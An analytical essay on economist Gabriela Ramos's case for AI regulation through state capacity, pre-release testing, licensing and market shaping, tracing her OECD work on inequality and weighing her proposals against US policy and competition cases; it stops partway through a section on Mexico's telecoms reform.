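# Gabriela Ramos on regulating AI: states, markets and accountability

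## Gabriela Ramos and the economic ideas behind her argument

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and international official who led UNESCO's work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) from 2020 to 2025. In articles, speeches and interviews between 2021 and 2024, she argued that AI is fundamentally a question of how societies govern themselves, so public institutions must direct it. In *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, Ramos (2023) wrote, "This is not about technology," and said the issue was the governance frameworks around the technology and the moral values behind them.

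She draws three demands from this. First, governments need state capacity, which means the staff, skills, money, information and legal powers to make and enforce rules. Second, they should practise market shaping, which means using rules, public money and incentives to steer what a market produces, as well as repairing its failures afterwards. She thinks this is urgent in AI because of market concentration, where a few firms hold most of a market. Third, someone must be legally responsible when an AI system does harm. This requires liability (a legal duty to compensate) and redress (a way for a harmed person to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy). She rejects self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own rules and no outside body can compel them.

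Ramos has spent most of her career in economic policy. She spent two decades at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation through which mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies, working on what she called "hard core economic issues" in *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (Ramos, 2025). She became its chief of staff and its "sherpa" to the G20, the envoy who prepares the organisation's part in summits of the largest economies. In 2020 she moved to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, as Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences. She was Mexico's candidate for Director-General in 2025. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists her as a senior fellow.

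The best-known product of her UNESCO years is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation), a legally non-binding statement of values, principles and policy measures that 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It aims to protect human rights, human dignity, gender equality and the environment. UNESCO has built two tools on it, one to assess the effects of particular AI systems and one to assess how ready a country is to govern them.

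### Her main texts on AI

Three texts from 2022 to 2024 contain most of Ramos's argument. She wrote the most widely read of them, *AI in the Common Interest*, with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, so its claims belong to both women. Ramos and Mazzucato (2022) called for an end to "light-touch self-regulation" and for governments able to shape the technology in the public interest. Project Syndicate's author page, *Gabriela Ramos*, dates the article 26 December 2022, less than a month after the release of ChatGPT.

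Ramos is the sole author of *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, published in the July–September 2023 issue of *Development Cooperation Review*, an Indian policy journal. It is the most detailed of the three on institutions. It carries the note "Views are personal", which matters because Ramos devoted much of the paper to UNESCO's programmes and a reader could easily take all of it for the agency's position.

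The remaining text, *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade*, is an automatic transcript of a panel at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Ramos joined the panel on 24 May 2024, according to the programme in Afeltra (2024), *Your Roadmap to AI at VivaTech 2024*. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the other panellists address her by name often enough to identify her replies. She spoke off the cuff and more bluntly than she writes. She told the audience that generative AI, which produces text and images, had been "a blessing in disguise" because it frightened political leaders, and leaders act when they are frightened.

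Her position predated that alarm. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release and shortly after the adoption of the Recommendation, she moderated a session of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. According to the IGF's rough captions, she opened by saying that five countries and 200 firms produced most AI, and that women made up 22 per cent of the staff. She later told Sony's head of AI ethics that some of the leading countries preferred light regulation for commercial reasons. UNESCO's members, she said, wanted "not more or less, but more effective regulatory frameworks".

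### What the OECD concluded from the 2008 crisis

The reasoning behind that position had taken shape at the OECD in the decade after the financial crisis. Ramos oversaw New Approaches to Economic Challenges (NAEC), a programme the OECD launched in 2012 to find out what its economists had got wrong. In the *Final NAEC Synthesis* (2015), the OECD admitted that policy analysis before the crisis had often put the efficiency of markets first, and had treated economic growth as an end rather than a means to people's well-being.

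The mistake was partly one of measurement. If ten people each earn 100 and one of them gets another 100, the average rises by 10 per cent, but the other nine earn the same as before. An economist who looks only at the average would count this as a success. The OECD therefore resolved to look at distributions as well as averages, to use data on individual households and firms, and to include finance in its analysis of the wider economy. It also wanted governments to assess who would gain and lose from a policy when choosing it.

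Ramos had already made this point to a general audience in an article for the OECD's 2014 yearbook, which HuffPost also published. She wrote that the benefits of growth "do not trickle down automatically". In 2010, the richest tenth of people in OECD countries had an average income 9.5 times that of the poorest tenth. In at least half of those countries, inequality grew more from 2007 to 2010 than in the previous twelve years.

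Ramos's economic ideas were influential inside the OECD but were not settled doctrine there. The OECD's *In-depth evaluation of the New Approaches to Economic Challenges (NAEC) Horizontal Project* (2024) credits the project with making inclusive growth a prominent part of the organisation's agenda. But member governments never backed the project unanimously, and the evaluators had difficulty finding tangible effects on national policy.

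Inclusive growth means economic growth whose gains and opportunities are widely shared. Ramos led the OECD's initiative of that name, including work on a report about slow productivity growth and high inequality, two problems that economists usually treated separately. In the preliminary version of the report, *The Productivity-Inclusiveness Nexus* (2016), the OECD found that trend growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) had declined after 2000 in about 90 per cent of its member countries. The ratio of the top tenth's income to the bottom tenth's had risen from about seven to one in the mid-1980s to almost ten to one in 2012. The richest tenth held half of all household wealth in the 18 countries with comparable data.

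The OECD tried to explain why productivity growth had slowed while technology advanced so fast by looking at the gap between firms. New technology was raising productivity, but only at the firms that had it. In manufacturing during the 2000s, productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year at firms on the technological frontier and by 0.5 per cent at the others. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 41 per cent and 5 per cent.

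The OECD then described a vicious circle. People with few skills and poor access to opportunities end up in insecure jobs at unproductive firms. Those jobs hold down productivity across the economy and increase pay inequality. Families in the poorest 40 per cent then invest less in education and training, so the next generation starts with fewer skills. If this is right, a government cannot fix productivity first and leave inequality for later, because low productivity and inequality make each other worse.

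The evidence for the two trends was stronger than the evidence for the circle. The OECD wrote of "some evidence" that the gap between firms had widened the gap in wages, and it left open whether productivity and inequality moved together because one drove the other or because both had a common cause. It also gave several possible reasons why the frontier firms had pulled away. They might be capturing rents (profits above what competition would allow) or attracting most of the scarce skilled workers, or weak firms might be surviving too long and tying up people and capital. This line of research continued after Ramos left the OECD. In *Productivity and inequality*, Soldani (2024) presented a new OECD report whose authors again urged governments to tackle the two problems together.

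### The empowering state

In February 2017 Ramos based a theory of government on these findings in *Towards an Empowering State* (Ramos, 2017). She criticised the old formula of "growth first, redistribution later", under which a government lets markets maximise output and then compensates the losers.

Ramos objected that much of the damage is permanent by the time compensation arrives. A child whose parents had not finished secondary school had a 15 per cent chance of reaching university, against 60 per cent for a child with at least one parent who had a tertiary education. A tax credit twenty years later does not make up for the missed schooling. Inequality also harms people who are not poor. Ramos cited OECD research that rising inequality had reduced economic growth by between 6 and 10 percentage points from 1990 to 2010 in a range of countries, including the United States, Britain and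 Mexico.

Ramos therefore argued that the state should act earlier. She considered a safety net vital but insufficient, and wanted a "launch pad" as well: good early schooling, training throughout adult life, income support for people between jobs, and perhaps even a universal basic income. She thought governments should count spending on education and health as investment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and she inferred that more people would be willing to start a business if welfare policy made failure less damaging. She also wanted the state to draw private finance into young industries, pay for basic research and keep competition fair between established firms and their challengers.

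Ramos did not mention AI in the essay, but she warned that digital technology, if governments managed it badly, would make jobs less secure and entrench "winner takes all" dynamics in the fastest-growing markets. She repeated the figures of 3.5 and 0.5 per cent from her own organisation's report, but attributed the gap to the power of multinational firms to lock in their advantages, through better access to technology and finance and through cheap labour and low-tax jurisdictions. This went further than the report, in which market power was one of several possible explanations. In her later writing on AI companies, she starts from the stronger claim.

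### Mazzucato's share

Some of the vocabulary in the 2022 article is Mazzucato's. Mission-oriented policy is her term for organising public investment and partnerships around a stated public goal, and her standard example is the Apollo programme. Ramos and Mazzucato proposed an AI mission in which governments would attach conditions to their money and invest alongside companies that accept public goals. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Role of a Mission-Oriented Framework for a Progressive Economy*, Mazzucato cites the joint argument as an application of her framework.

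Ramos and Mazzucato already had a connection through the OECD. Mazzucato's curriculum vitae (2025) lists her as a member of the OECD Secretary-General's Advisory Group on a New Growth Narrative from 2018 to 2020. The group's report, *Beyond Growth* (OECD, 2019), gives Ramos's address as a contact. According to a Newswise press release, *Leading economists call on governments to go 'beyond growth'*, the report argues that governments should shape markets and steer economic change as well as correct market failures. The idea of market shaping was therefore circulating in Ramos's part of the OECD three years before she applied it to AI. She probably took it from Mazzucato, though this is an inference from dates and wording. The 2017 essay, which predates the group, already gave the state a role in financing new industries.

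Her later texts give some idea of what she kept. In 2023 Ramos credited the joint article twice, for the claim that governance needs a great leap in capacity and for the pairing of new institutions with investment in skills. She dropped the language of missions but kept the language of shaping. In *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade* she wrote several times about how policies "can shape these markets".

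### From growth to AI

Ramos has drawn some of the links between her economics and her views on AI herself, most clearly in her joint article with Mazzucato. They argued that when governments leave markets alone, the state and the taxpayer have to come to the rescue afterwards, as in 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, at great cost and with lasting social damage. They added that with AI, nobody knows whether a later rescue would even be enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Gabriela Ramos*, credits her with helping to negotiate the international responses to both crises.

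The banking crisis fits the argument reasonably well, and better than the pandemic does, although banks already had regulators in 2008 and some of the failure was theirs. The pandemic did not come from an unregulated market, so it is better evidence of the harm caused by unprepared governments than of the harm caused by self-regulation. Her conclusion still holds, but on the narrower ground that late intervention is expensive. In 2023 Ramos turned it into a specific demand that companies be required to test AI for safety and trustworthiness before putting it on the market, as with any other major product.

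In 2025 Ramos also linked UNESCO's AI work to a platform of 50 multinational companies that she had launched at the OECD to reduce inequality. She described the AI work as a second case of getting willing partners to move first, which is a lesson about diplomacy more than economics.

The rest is inference from comparing the texts. Her 2023 paper cites neither the NAEC synthesis nor the productivity report. The only OECD study it cites is about what it costs workers to change occupation. Still, her argument about AI clearly resembles the one she made at the OECD, where she insisted that growth was a means to well-being. On the VivaTech panel she asked of AI, "What do we need these technologies for?" In *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade*, she said that companies had developed them for profit, and that profit could remain a purpose but not the only one.

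Ramos also carried her attention to who gains into her work on AI. For her, ethics "means asking: Who wins? Who loses?", which is close to what NAEC had wanted governments to ask of any economic policy. This focus set her apart from some of the technologists she debated. At VivaTech, the director of a Paris AI research institute named misuse by badly informed users as the main danger, and a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face agreed that the remedy was largely education. Ramos did not object to education, but she thought it was not enough. The impact was "systemic", she replied in *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade*: AI was changing labour markets and competition between countries, and officials were using it to decide who received welfare benefits.

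## Why governments need the capacity to regulate AI

People cannot protect themselves from systemic effects just by learning to use AI carefully. Ramos concludes that governments have to act, but she thinks most do not yet have the state capacity to do so.

A government can ban biased hiring software and still lack this capacity, if it employs nobody who can tell whether a program is biased. A government with millions of teachers, soldiers and clerks may have no one who can test a language model. Capacity can also vary widely between agencies of the same government. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, according to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the consumer protection and competition laws that have made up most American regulation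 of AI, had $430 million in 2023, about one-seventeenth as much. The comparison is rough, because the FDA also oversees food and cosmetics.

Ramos told an audience at a film festival in Guanajuato, Mexico, that it was necessary to know how to regulate AI as well as to regulate it, Márquez (2023) reported in *Gabriela Ramos, Unesco*.

### The steps of the argument

Across her texts, the case for state capacity runs roughly as follows:

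1. AI affects whole societies, including people who never chose to use it.
2. Companies follow the incentives that governments give them. "Business will always take advantage of the environment," Ramos said in *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade*, and she expected firms to use any loophole they found.
3. Repairing the damage afterwards is expensive and may fail.
4. Public bodies must therefore understand AI systems and make sure that someone tests them before they spread.

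The claim about companies has exceptions, and Ramos admits some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit security flaws in software, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). This only slightly weakens her argument, since a competitor with a similar model could have released it without such limits.

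The last step of the argument is weaker, because Ramos starts from effects on labour markets and on competition between countries, which are the effects product testing is least likely to catch. A test before release can show that a hiring program rejects qualified women or that a model helps people write malicious code, but not what will happen to wages in a profession once thousands of firms have bought the same lawful product. Governments would need engineers to examine products before release, and economists and statisticians to track these wider effects afterwards.

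### What Ramos proposed in 2023

In her 2023 paper, Ramos wrote that AI should be "a State – not a government" policy. The phrase, common in Spanish-speaking politics, means a policy that outlasts the government that introduced it. She considered it good practice for countries to set up a high-level office to coordinate their AI strategies, but did not think this was enough.

Events in the United States have since illustrated her concern. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Ramos praised it at VivaTech for insisting on evaluation before products reach the market, but it required less than that. As the AI Now Institute explains, it made companies report to the government on how they evaluated the safety of systems above a certain computing threshold, which was just above the largest model then in use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and signed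 his own in June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of new models before release.

CAISI, a government centre, has voluntary agreements with the major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration created this testing process and the Trump administration kept it. The testing staff outlasted the original policy, which modestly supports Ramos's preference for permanent institutions over strategies.

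She also proposed that governments strengthen their data protection authorities, or build new independent agencies, like the FDA, to "assess and licence AI developments". She wrote only that the idea "should be seriously considered". Her remaining proposal was to invest heavily in skills, both among officials and in the wider labour market.

Licensing went beyond what UNESCO's members had agreed. Under their *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), developers and other "AI actors" should broadly test any system identified as a potential risk to human rights before releasing it. Companies may do this testing themselves, although governments should provide for external review. The member states also encouraged one another to consider certification, which they classed as "soft governance", but none of these measures gives a regulator the power to keep a product off the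 market.

Many others shared Ramos's view in 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving the most advanced AI, lists supporters of licensing, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, two US senators (one from each party) and the head of the RAND research institute. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) thought that only the riskiest AI activities warranted a licence. They added that requiring a licence to release a model might not be enough, because thieves could steal the model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. A developer might therefore need a licence even to build the model.

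### How drug licensing works and where AI fits it badly

The FDA gained its powers after disasters. A poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people in the 1930s, and from 1938 manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to show that the drug worked.

The burden of proof is on the drug company. It first agrees with FDA staff on an end point, a measurable result that will count as success for a particular disease. Sometimes they choose a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as a smaller tumour instead of a longer remission. The company then runs trials, and the agency weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. The company cannot market the drug without approval, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. After approval, the agency collects reports of side effects and can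 seek a recall, but the AI Now Institute found that the agency's influence falls sharply once a drug is on sale.

This procedure needs a product with a known purpose. A company tests a drug for a named disease, but people use the same language model to write contracts, software and school essays, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. There is also no agreed end point, because developers of general-purpose models rarely make a specific claim that a regulator could check, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a chatbot to "work". Finally, a drug stays the same after approval, while developers update their models frequently. Requiring a new licence for every update will overwhelm the agency, but if updates don't need one, the licence will soon cover a system that no longer exists.

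Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute sees similar problems with using aviation and nuclear regulation as models for AI regulation. In a chapter of UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), he argues that both assume engineers can specify a system completely and trace the causes of its failures. Neither assumption holds for AI systems that learn their behaviour from data.

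The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications much better than the general models they are built on. For general models, it suggests mandatory documentation and perhaps methods from financial regulation, where supervisors look for risks to the whole system. Ramos's proposal therefore seems sound for AI in hiring, medicine and welfare, which are among the uses she mentions most. A regulator could test a general-purpose model for a few specific dangers, such as help with weapons, but could not certify it as safe and effective as the FDA does a drug.

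In the United States, the June 2026 order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted by NPR. A month later the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, again ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly large companies had read the rules. Under an openly debated licensing law, every developer would at least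 have known what the government expected.

### Expertise, speed and control

Ramos argued in 2023 that governments should spend much more on hiring specialists and retraining their own staff because they do not understand AI well enough. Critics often cite this lack of understanding as a reason not to regulate. CAISI is some evidence that a government can build the expertise. The FDA's history also suggests that a regulator can start without all the knowledge it needs. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose work the AI Now Institute draws on, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. An AI regulator that demanded evidence before release might produce expertise in the same way.

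But hiring has risks. Staff move between the FDA and the companies it regulates, and the agency depends partly on industry fees. A small country would also struggle to recruit people whom AI companies want, and Ramos does not explain how it would compete for them.

At VivaTech, Ramos argued instead that governments could judge AI by its outcomes without understanding how it worked inside. A court can establish that a job applicant suffered discrimination without reading the algorithm. This approach is reasonable for harm that has already happened, but it does not help an agency decide whether to let a new model onto the market. The testing she demands before release still requires technical staff.

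The Paris research director on the VivaTech panel objected that regulation was slow. The European Union's AI Act had taken about two and a half years, and generative AI had arrived in the meantime. Ramos answered that much of the necessary law already existed. People had rights to privacy and to protection from discrimination and manipulation, and many countries had public bodies that gave citizens access to official information. She said governments could equip those bodies for AI now. They could also give people a right to know when an automated decision affects them, which she did not think was especially difficult.

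This works well when AI is used to commit familiar wrongs. It works less well for new abilities such as those of Mythos Preview, since a right against discrimination does not help a hospital whose network has been attacked. Governments can respond quickly to such cases, but often by choosing measures that lack legal force. President Trump, for example, signed his order about two months after Anthropic's announcement, but it relies on the companies' cooperation.

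Others maintain that nobody can regulate AI, because it changes too fast, it is used everywhere, and someone else will build whatever a large company is forbidden to build. Ramos compared this with claims once made about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that "regulation has generally worked for them".

The record of the two treaties is more mixed than that. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate, which by July 2023 had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, but investigators found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while belonging to it. The difference supports Ramos's wider view that rules need people who can check them, but it does not show that AI would be equally easy to control. The treaties ban weapons that have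 few legitimate customers, while most governments want AI to be widely used. A company can also publish a model for anyone to copy, and no inspector can then recall it. In a later article for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Ramos observed that open-source models and falling costs had widened access to AI.

Ramos could have given a better reply by pointing out that the FDA already approves medical devices that contain AI. The general claim that AI cannot be regulated is therefore false. It is harder to determine which uses and which developers a regulator can reach.

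### Why Ramos rejected a pause

In March 2023 more than a thousand technology specialists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. UNESCO responded within days that governments should put its Recommendation into effect. According to Fox News, the agency announced that the Recommendation provided all the necessary safeguards. Ramos argued similarly in her paper, writing "We do not need a pause". She wanted governments to redouble their efforts to shape the technology instead.

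Like Ramos, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, thought AI was moving faster than governments, but he wanted to slow it down. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, he explained that a pause would let regulation catch up. He did not want to ban AI research.

Ramos was right that a pause does not train officials, and six months is short compared with the two and a half years the AI Act took. But she seems too confident in the Recommendation, which was voluntary and predated ChatGPT. In the same paper she called the gap between regulators and the market significant and asked for a "quantum leap" in governance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the necessary safeguards already existed. Her licensing proposal also involves a kind of pause, since an agency that refuses a licence stops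 one product until its maker can show that it is safe.

### When the state is the danger

A government with more capacity can do more harm as well as more good. With Mazzucato in 2022, and again alone in 2023, Ramos warned that authorities in some countries were using facial recognition to monitor dissidents and carry out mass surveillance. At VivaTech she said the Recommendation had "banned" mass surveillance and social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), but its wording is milder: AI systems "should not be used" for these purposes. UNESCO's members also agreed that public authorities should assess their own AI systems and prohibit any use that would violate human rights, although no international body can make them do so.

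The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a harder case because a democratic government refused limits that a company had requested. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation.

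The Pentagon has enough staff, money and legal powers, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the dispute. A private company should not decide what an elected government's army may do either, and Ramos's general position would also count against that. Her argument therefore also requires that some other public body can restrain the one using AI. Parts of her programme, such as independent agencies and her emphasis on the rule of law, support this, but she presents independence mainly as a way to supervise companies. An agency that licenses AI would also need to be independent of the ministries that buy it. Otherwise, a government could threaten a developer's licence to win a dispute over a contract.

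### What governments have built

In the Recommendation, UNESCO promised its members a method for working out how prepared they were, and the resulting readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to govern AI. In mid-2023 Ramos said about 30 countries were using the Recommendation or working with UNESCO on national rules. By 2025 she said 70 countries were carrying out assessments, and according to her current profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she has led their deployment in more than 80. These totals may not measure the same thing. They are good evidence that governments want help, but a country can complete an assessment without changing anything.

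Ramos's main example of an assessment that led to change is Chile's. In her 2025 interview, she said a Chilean minister had used it, found serious gaps in the country's data privacy laws, and reformed them "thanks to that process". She gave this account while running for UNESCO's top post, and the dates suggest that it gives the assessment too much credit. Chile's government had sent its data protection bill to Congress in 2017, four years before the Recommendation existed, and the law appeared in 2024. The assessment may have helped push a stalled reform through, but it cannot have started it.

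The EU's AI Act requires member states to give their supervisory authorities adequate money and equipment, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a government could claim to comply with a very small team. According to UNESCO's volume on its May 2025 meeting of supervisors, participants stressed that authorities needed "new reflexes" as well as legal powers, and that they learned fastest from one another. Zandermann suggests that new supervisors start by naming a responsible official and building a library of past cases. Real-time monitoring of AI systems can wait until an authority has more experience.

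Britain has concentrated on testing. Its AI Security Institute examines advanced models but has no legal power to block their release. At VivaTech, Ramos welcomed this and other public institutes, saying that governments were creating them "because we need to know". According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Biden administration set up the American testing process to mirror similar institutes in Britain and the EU.

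An institute like Britain's can give a government some of the technical knowledge Ramos wants it to have. But if a test reveals a serious danger, the company still decides whether to release the model.

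## Market concentration, competition and public money

Ramos wants governments to change the structure of the AI market as well as test its products, because a company that alone decides whether to release a model has more power when its customers have no alternative. But she tends to treat three problems as one: a few countries do most of the work on AI, a few firms hold large shares of some AI markets, and a few organisations control much of the data from which AI systems learn. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, if European governments merged their AI companies into one, AI would become less concentrated by country but more concentrated by firm.

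### What the 80 per cent figures measure

In 2022 Ramos and Mazzucato wrote that China and the United States had accounted for 80 per cent of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021. They then described "a massive power imbalance" between the owners of the technology and everyone else. In 2024, in *Where Will GenAI Take Us in the Next Decade*, Ramos spoke of "two countries developing 80% of the AI products". The first figure measures investment and the second measures products, so the second does not update the first, and neither measures any firm's market power.

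Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Suppose firms from two countries hold 80 per cent of a market. Forty equal firms would each have 2 per cent and together contribute 40 × 2² = 160 points, while two equal firms would each have 40 per cent and contribute 2 × 40² = 3,200. The remaining 20 per cent of the market can add at most 400. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so the same 80 per cent could describe a competitive market or something close to a duopoly.

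Cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI developers depend, provides better evidence for her concern. Mazzucato and Valletti (2025), in *Governing AI for the public interest*, published by Arab News, put the combined market share of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at 67 per cent. Even if the three had equal shares, which would give the lowest possible total, they would contribute almost 1,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

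Other parts of the industry may look different. *Public AI* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, divides AI into layers of computing power, data and models, with applications on top. According to the article, a few firms control most of the best models as well as the chips and the cloud, but public alternatives face fewer obstacles in data and models than in computing. An authority would have to define a market and calculate an index for each layer.

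Concentration by country still matters because it has effects the index does not measure. A country without AI developers depends on companies that answer to another government, and most of the profits and skilled jobs go abroad. Ramos warned at the 2024 Paris Peace Forum that AI could widen global inequalities for this reason, according to GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos*.

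### From concentration to discrimination

Ramos also thinks that concentration causes discrimination. On the VivaTech panel, she argued that data mostly represent the countries able to gather and use them, and that this leads to high concentration "at the upstream" (collecting data and building models) and discrimination "at the downstream" (using them in decisions about people).

The data are plausibly lopsided. In her 2023 paper Ramos noted that half the world lacked adequate internet access, and that only 21 per cent of women in low-income countries used the internet. People who are rarely online leave little data for a model to learn from. But this imbalance results from unequal access, and it would remain even with a hundred competing firms, because they would all collect data from the same internet. A very large firm might even do better than its smaller rivals, since it could afford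 to buy data in neglected languages.

Lopsided data can cause discrimination, but Ramos herself listed other causes in 2023, including AI teams that lack diversity and opaque algorithms. Complete data can also lead to discrimination. If a company has rarely promoted women, a program trained on its full personnel records may learn to prefer men.

Concentration makes discrimination harder to escape. Suppose five employers use five different hiring programs, each of which wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten, independently of the others. The chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 1 in 100,000. If all five employers buy the same program, and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. More competition would therefore help such an applicant even if no single program became fairer. Making the programs fairer requires better data and testing.

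### Competition and openness

At VivaTech, Ramos called for "reducing the high concentration, allowing for more companies" and more countries to develop the technology, but she did not explain how. In her three main texts, she does not discuss when an authority should block a merger, break up a company or bring a case against a dominant one.

In the Recommendation, UNESCO's members agreed to consider measures to "prevent abuse of dominant market positions, including by monopolies", whether the dominance is in data, research, technology or a market. They also agreed to assess the relevant markets and to give special consideration to poorer countries, which are more exposed to such abuse because they often lack infrastructure and regulation. Like most competition law, the provision is aimed at abuse, so a firm may keep a large market share that it won fairly. The Recommendation contains no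 thresholds or penalties.

A recent American case shows what enforcement might involve. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 the judge ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for its AI app Gemini. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had started to compete with search engines. The order to share data is one answer to the question "Who can use the data?", which Ramos asked at VivaTech and left open.

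Ramos and Mazzucato also wanted governments to require large technology companies to be "more open and transparent", but did not say what the companies should be open about. In 2023 Ramos complained that some developers would not disclose their training data, and she wanted chatbots to give real references for factual claims. Such disclosure helps regulators and users, but it does little to change which companies dominate the market.

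Open-weight models could change more. Their developers publish the numerical values that a model has learned, so anyone can run and adapt it, though they still need suitable computers. As *Public AI* points out, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its highly capable R1 model with less computing power than many American laboratories used, and then shared it. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Resisting digital feudalism* (2025), Mazzucato thought it too early to tell whether such efficiency might weaken the dominance of the cloud companies.

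### Public money and public capability

Ramos and Mazzucato proposed that governments attach conditions to public funding so that the public shares the rewards of its investment as well as the risks. They gave no examples, but a government might offer a start-up free computing time if it publishes the resulting model, or take a stake in the company. UNESCO's members had already agreed on one condition in the Recommendation, that public money for technology should go to inclusive programmes and companies "with clear gender representation".

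In 2025 Mazzucato and Valletti complained that governments usually gave technology companies "lucrative unstructured deals with no conditionalities attached". One reason may be that governments have little bargaining power. A university laboratory will accept conditions in return for computing time, but a company that can raise billions from investors can turn down a grant that comes with them. Governments probably have more influence over the largest firms as customers than as funders.

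Governments lose influence over a supplier they cannot do without. Ramos and Mazzucato argued that outsourcing had made it harder for the public sector to build skills. A ministry that pays a company to build and run its welfare software does not learn to do the work itself, so it hires the company again. After several contracts, it may no longer be able to tell whether the price is fair or the system is accurate. Ramos and Mazzucato wanted governments to be able to develop AI for sensitive uses without relying on private companies. They also wanted ministries to use compatible technical standards, which should make it easier to change suppliers.

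Several governments have since invested in computing power for public use. *Public AI* lists a pilot programme in the United States, the EU's AI Factories, and projects in Canada and India. Britain announced in January 2025 that it would increase publicly controlled AI computing power twentyfold by 2030. These projects can help researchers and small companies that could not otherwise afford to train models. But a public data centre still needs chips, and only a few companies design and make the best ones. A government may then depend less on cloud companies but more on chip companies.

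That article accepts that some dependence is unavoidable and recommends a few targeted investments in computing, along with public datasets and open models, including small ones for particular public services. This seems the most realistic version of what Ramos and Mazzucato wanted. A health ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines need not worry that the supplier will withdraw it or raise the price, though it needs staff who can maintain it.

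### Mexico's telecoms reform

Ramos has some experience of changing a concentrated market. In her 2025 interview, she said of her work on Mexico's telecoms reform that "we achieved a 70 per cent decrease in prices of mobile telephony". She was defending international organisations and did not mention AI at this point, but the reform is a good test of whether governments can shape markets.

In January 2012 the OECD published its first review of the sector, *OECD Review of Telecommunication Policy and Regulation in Mexico* (Wyckoff, 2012), which estimated that weak competition had cost the country $26 billion a year between 2005 and 2009, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Telcel, the mobile market leader, had a market share unmatched in the OECD. The regulator could do little about this, because companies could ask a court to suspend any decision, sometimes for years, and two authorities often had to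 handle the same case.

To make the estimate, OECD economists used data from other member countries to work out what Mexican prices and subscriptions would have been with more competition (*Estimation of Loss in Consumer Surplus Resulting from Excessive Pricing*). Hausman and Ros (2012) disputed the result in a report commissioned by Telcel's parent company, América Móvil, but the OECD stood by its work.

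Mexico amended its constitution in 2013 and created an independent regulator, the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), along with specialised courts to hear appeals. It also lifted the limits on foreign investment in telecoms, and the American company AT&T bought two Mexican operators. On 6 March 2014 the IFT declared América Móvil dominant and imposed special obligations on it. The regulator could require a dominant company to share infrastructure with its rivals or run its network separately from its retail business.

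The reform also ended charges for long-distance calls and stopped operators from charging more for calls to other networks, according to TVyVideo's *Brief balance 10 years after the Telecom Reform in Mexico*. Such surcharges favour the largest operator, because its customers can reach the most people at the cheaper rate.

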